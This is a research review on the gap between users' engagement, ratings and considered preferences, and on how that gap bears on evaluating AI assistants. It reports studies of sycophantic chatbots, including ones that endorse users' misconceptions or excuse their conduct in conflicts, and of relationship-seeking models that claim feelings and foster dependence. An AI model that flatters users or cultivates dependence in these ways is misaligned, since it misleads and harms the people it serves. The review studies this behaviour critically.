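### An impulsive self and a reflective self

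In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a company that wants to please its users could make them worse off by learning from their behaviour. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may hope someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a user consumes items such as videos one after another. The user's impulsive self reacts to each item first. With probability p, the item hooks this self and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the user's reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth v to the reflective self, and W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time it takes. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth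 nothing to it, but the user stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the impulsive self adds another p/(1 − p). This gives

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected benefit isn't negative. In the table, v = 2 and W = 1.

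| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hooks the user | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half the items hook the user | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Two-thirds hook the user | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
| Three-quarters hook the user | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| Nothing hooks the user, but interest lasts longer | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |

As the content becomes more compulsive, use doubles from two items to four while the benefit falls to zero, and then the user abruptly quits. A company that saw visits grow from two items to three couldn't tell whether the benefit had fallen to 1 or risen to 3.

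Compulsive content isn't always bad for the user, because it may also be more valuable. If the change that hooked the user on half the items had also raised the value of each item from 2 to 3, the benefit would have risen from 2 to 3.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, so their model shows how behaviour could mislead a company but not how often it does. The model also concerns time spent, which is easier to inflate than a choice between two finished answers. An assistant that ended every reply with a tempting offer to say more could lengthen Ruth's conversations without winning any side-by-side comparison.

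### Engagement and approval on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

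Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets than when they saw the newest first. But participants valued the algorithm's tweets only slightly more (0.06 standard deviations) and its political tweets less (0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They also left people feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17).

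Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they asked for may therefore have narrowed the range of opinion they saw. With only about 20 tweets to rank, though, there may have been few civil ones from the other side to include.

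Many tweets got the same rating because people could answer only yes, no or indifferent. The researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility between the two sides, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This worked by adding the researchers' own goal to what users had said.

Milli and colleagues call participants' answers "stated preferences", but participants were reacting to particular tweets, much as people in PRISM rated particular replies. The experiment therefore shows that engagement can conflict with considered ratings, but not that following a general self-description, such as "less politics", would have led to better tweets than the algorithm picked.

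### Assistants that agree too much

Ratings can mislead too, especially when an assistant is sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters the user even when criticism would be more useful. People rate a model more highly when it shares their opinion, and training on ratings made the models in *PRISM-X* more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

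In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured both how much people liked an assistant and how it affected their judgement. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o, and randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how the "justified" group differed from the "unjustified" group on seven-point scales.

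| Measure | Effect of the sycophantic model |
|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +0.61 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict | −0.49 |

A company that went by the first two measures would choose the model that left people less willing to make amends. However, nobody knows which participants had been in the wrong, and some may have had nothing to apologise for. In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had judged the narrator to be at fault. Participants again rated the sycophantic response more highly, and it again made them less willing to make amends, this time by 1.34 points. The Reddit judgments gave that experiment a standard for who was wrong, but the conflicts weren't the participants' own.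 Both experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

The comparison model was also told to find fault, so the results don't show whether an ordinary assistant does harm. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a 2025 study of political opinions by Steve Rathje and colleagues found that conversations with sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but found no effect from standard models.

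People may not notice when a chatbot's agreement makes their work worse. Bo and colleagues had 24 students who were new to machine learning repair two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot but rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The sample was small, and both chatbots received a list of the student's misconceptions, which an ordinary assistant wouldn't have.

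Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary one. Yet when 200 people each discussed public policy with one of these versions or one of two sycophantic ones, those who used the accurate version were less satisfied than those who used the ordinary one (an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41) and trusted the assistant less. In an earlier international survey, people most often said they wanted AI to be truthful.

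Participants weren't knowingly choosing errors, though this looks like a conflict between what people say and what they reward. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but satisfaction in debates about matters such as a four-day week, where accuracy had less chance to help. The accurate version also had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and answer briefly, so people may have disliked its manner. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably between versions.

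Conlon and Schwardmann give the best reason to doubt that sycophancy usually does harm. In their study, 1,510 Americans each did ten tasks from a set of 30, including investing money and estimating taxes. Participants stated their initial leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot. About 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised favoured the person's initial leaning. Even so, talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts, 82% had predicted that it would move them further apart.

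When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, people who leaned in opposite directions no longer moved closer together. Users also found it slightly less useful and were no more interested in talking to it again. Naveed and Fain found that people rated the sycophantic versions they tested no higher than the ordinary one. People seem to like a certain amount of agreement, which ordinary assistants already provide, so following their choices won't necessarily make assistants more and more sycophantic.

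### Liking an assistant and wanting to return

A single session can't show whether people still like an assistant once the novelty has worn off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to create five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that sought a relationship by joking, confiding and claiming feelings.

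Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to repeat it. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Over the same sessions, people became sadder about conversations ending, and slightly more so with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the month, those who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, though their emotional and social health was no better.

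The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence, because they wanted the AI more over time but liked it less. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two trends had been unrelated. This makes the 23% figure less alarming than it sounds. Comparing people randomly assigned to different versions of the AI gives better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern of wanting more and liking less.

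In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested agreement over a similar period. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none, and those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral AI were (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

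In another of their experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three AIs without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice was a good measure of which AI they preferred talking to, but a company could easily misread it as a judgement of the advice.

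### The case for trusting choices

People filling in a form may describe who they would like to be. Some Netflix members, for example, gave documentaries five stars but watched silly films more often. Expressions of regret can mislead too. Someone whose friends disapprove of her talking to a chatbot may say she spends too long on it, even if stopping would not make her happier. If so, her behavior is better evidence of what she wants than anything she says before or afterwards.

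People also learn from seeing an answer. Ruth ticked "concise" before she had read any of the assistant's replies. If a long reply warns her that two of her medicines interact and a short one doesn't, she is right to pick the long one. She is using information she didn't have when she filled in the form, so the mismatch doesn't show weak will.

It is also not obvious that what people say they want on reflection should always override what they choose later. A person may make strict resolutions in January and be glad in March that she broke them. If an assistant refused her a long chat because she had once asked for brevity, it would be putting its maker's interpretation of an old statement above a clear request. The company may also prefer the interpretation that favors brevity because short answers cost less to produce.

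*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that people can lose out when their choice is overridden. Participants said whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. The AI's support got higher ratings than a human's only among people who had chosen the AI. Their initial choice therefore helped predict who would benefit, and a company would lose that information if it gave everybody the option that did best on average.

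But talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it again, whether or not they had chosen it the first time. In a separate study, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days, and their preferences shifted from humans towards AI when the conversations were personal. A person's first choice can therefore be informative about what she wants, while her later choices can partly result from what the company has given her.

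These arguments show that a mismatch doesn't always count against the choice. They are most persuasive when the person can see what matters at the moment she chooses. Ruth can tell whether she enjoys an answer's tone, but not whether its advice will damage a friendship. Similarly, the students repairing programs couldn't tell that their chatbot was misleading them.

### Matching the outcome to the decision

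A blind choice between two answers is usually the best test of style preferences, such as tone, formatting or length, because Ruth can judge much of what matters by reading the answers. Both should contain the same facts and advice, or she may choose the longer one for its extra content. She should also choose again after a few weeks, since a warm tone can lose its appeal.

The effects of advice should be measured some time after it is given. If Ruth asks how to handle a quarrel with her sister, a company could ask her a month later whether the advice helped and whether the two are speaking again. Her instruction to tell her when she is wrong should be tested the same way, because a correction may be unpleasant to read but valuable later. Even after a month, her satisfaction alone isn't enough to judge the advice. If she never apologised, she may not know what an apology would have achieved,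 so the company should compare people who randomly received different kinds of advice.

Delayed surveys also lose respondents. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI answered a second survey about a year after the first. If dissatisfied users are less likely to reply, the later ratings will be too favourable.

Limits that people set on themselves should be judged by whether those people still endorse them on reflection. Suppose Ruth is learning Spanish and tells her assistant not to translate a sentence until she has tried it herself. When she is tired, she will often ask for the translation anyway. Those requests don't show that she has stopped wanting the limit, because she set it for the moments when she would want to break it. At the end of the week, the assistant could show her how often the limit applied and ask whether she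 wants to keep it.

The objection about paternalism is much weaker here, because Ruth chose the limit and can remove it. A short delay before the removal takes effect would keep her from lifting the limit in a moment of impatience. If she still wants it gone the next morning, the assistant should remove it.
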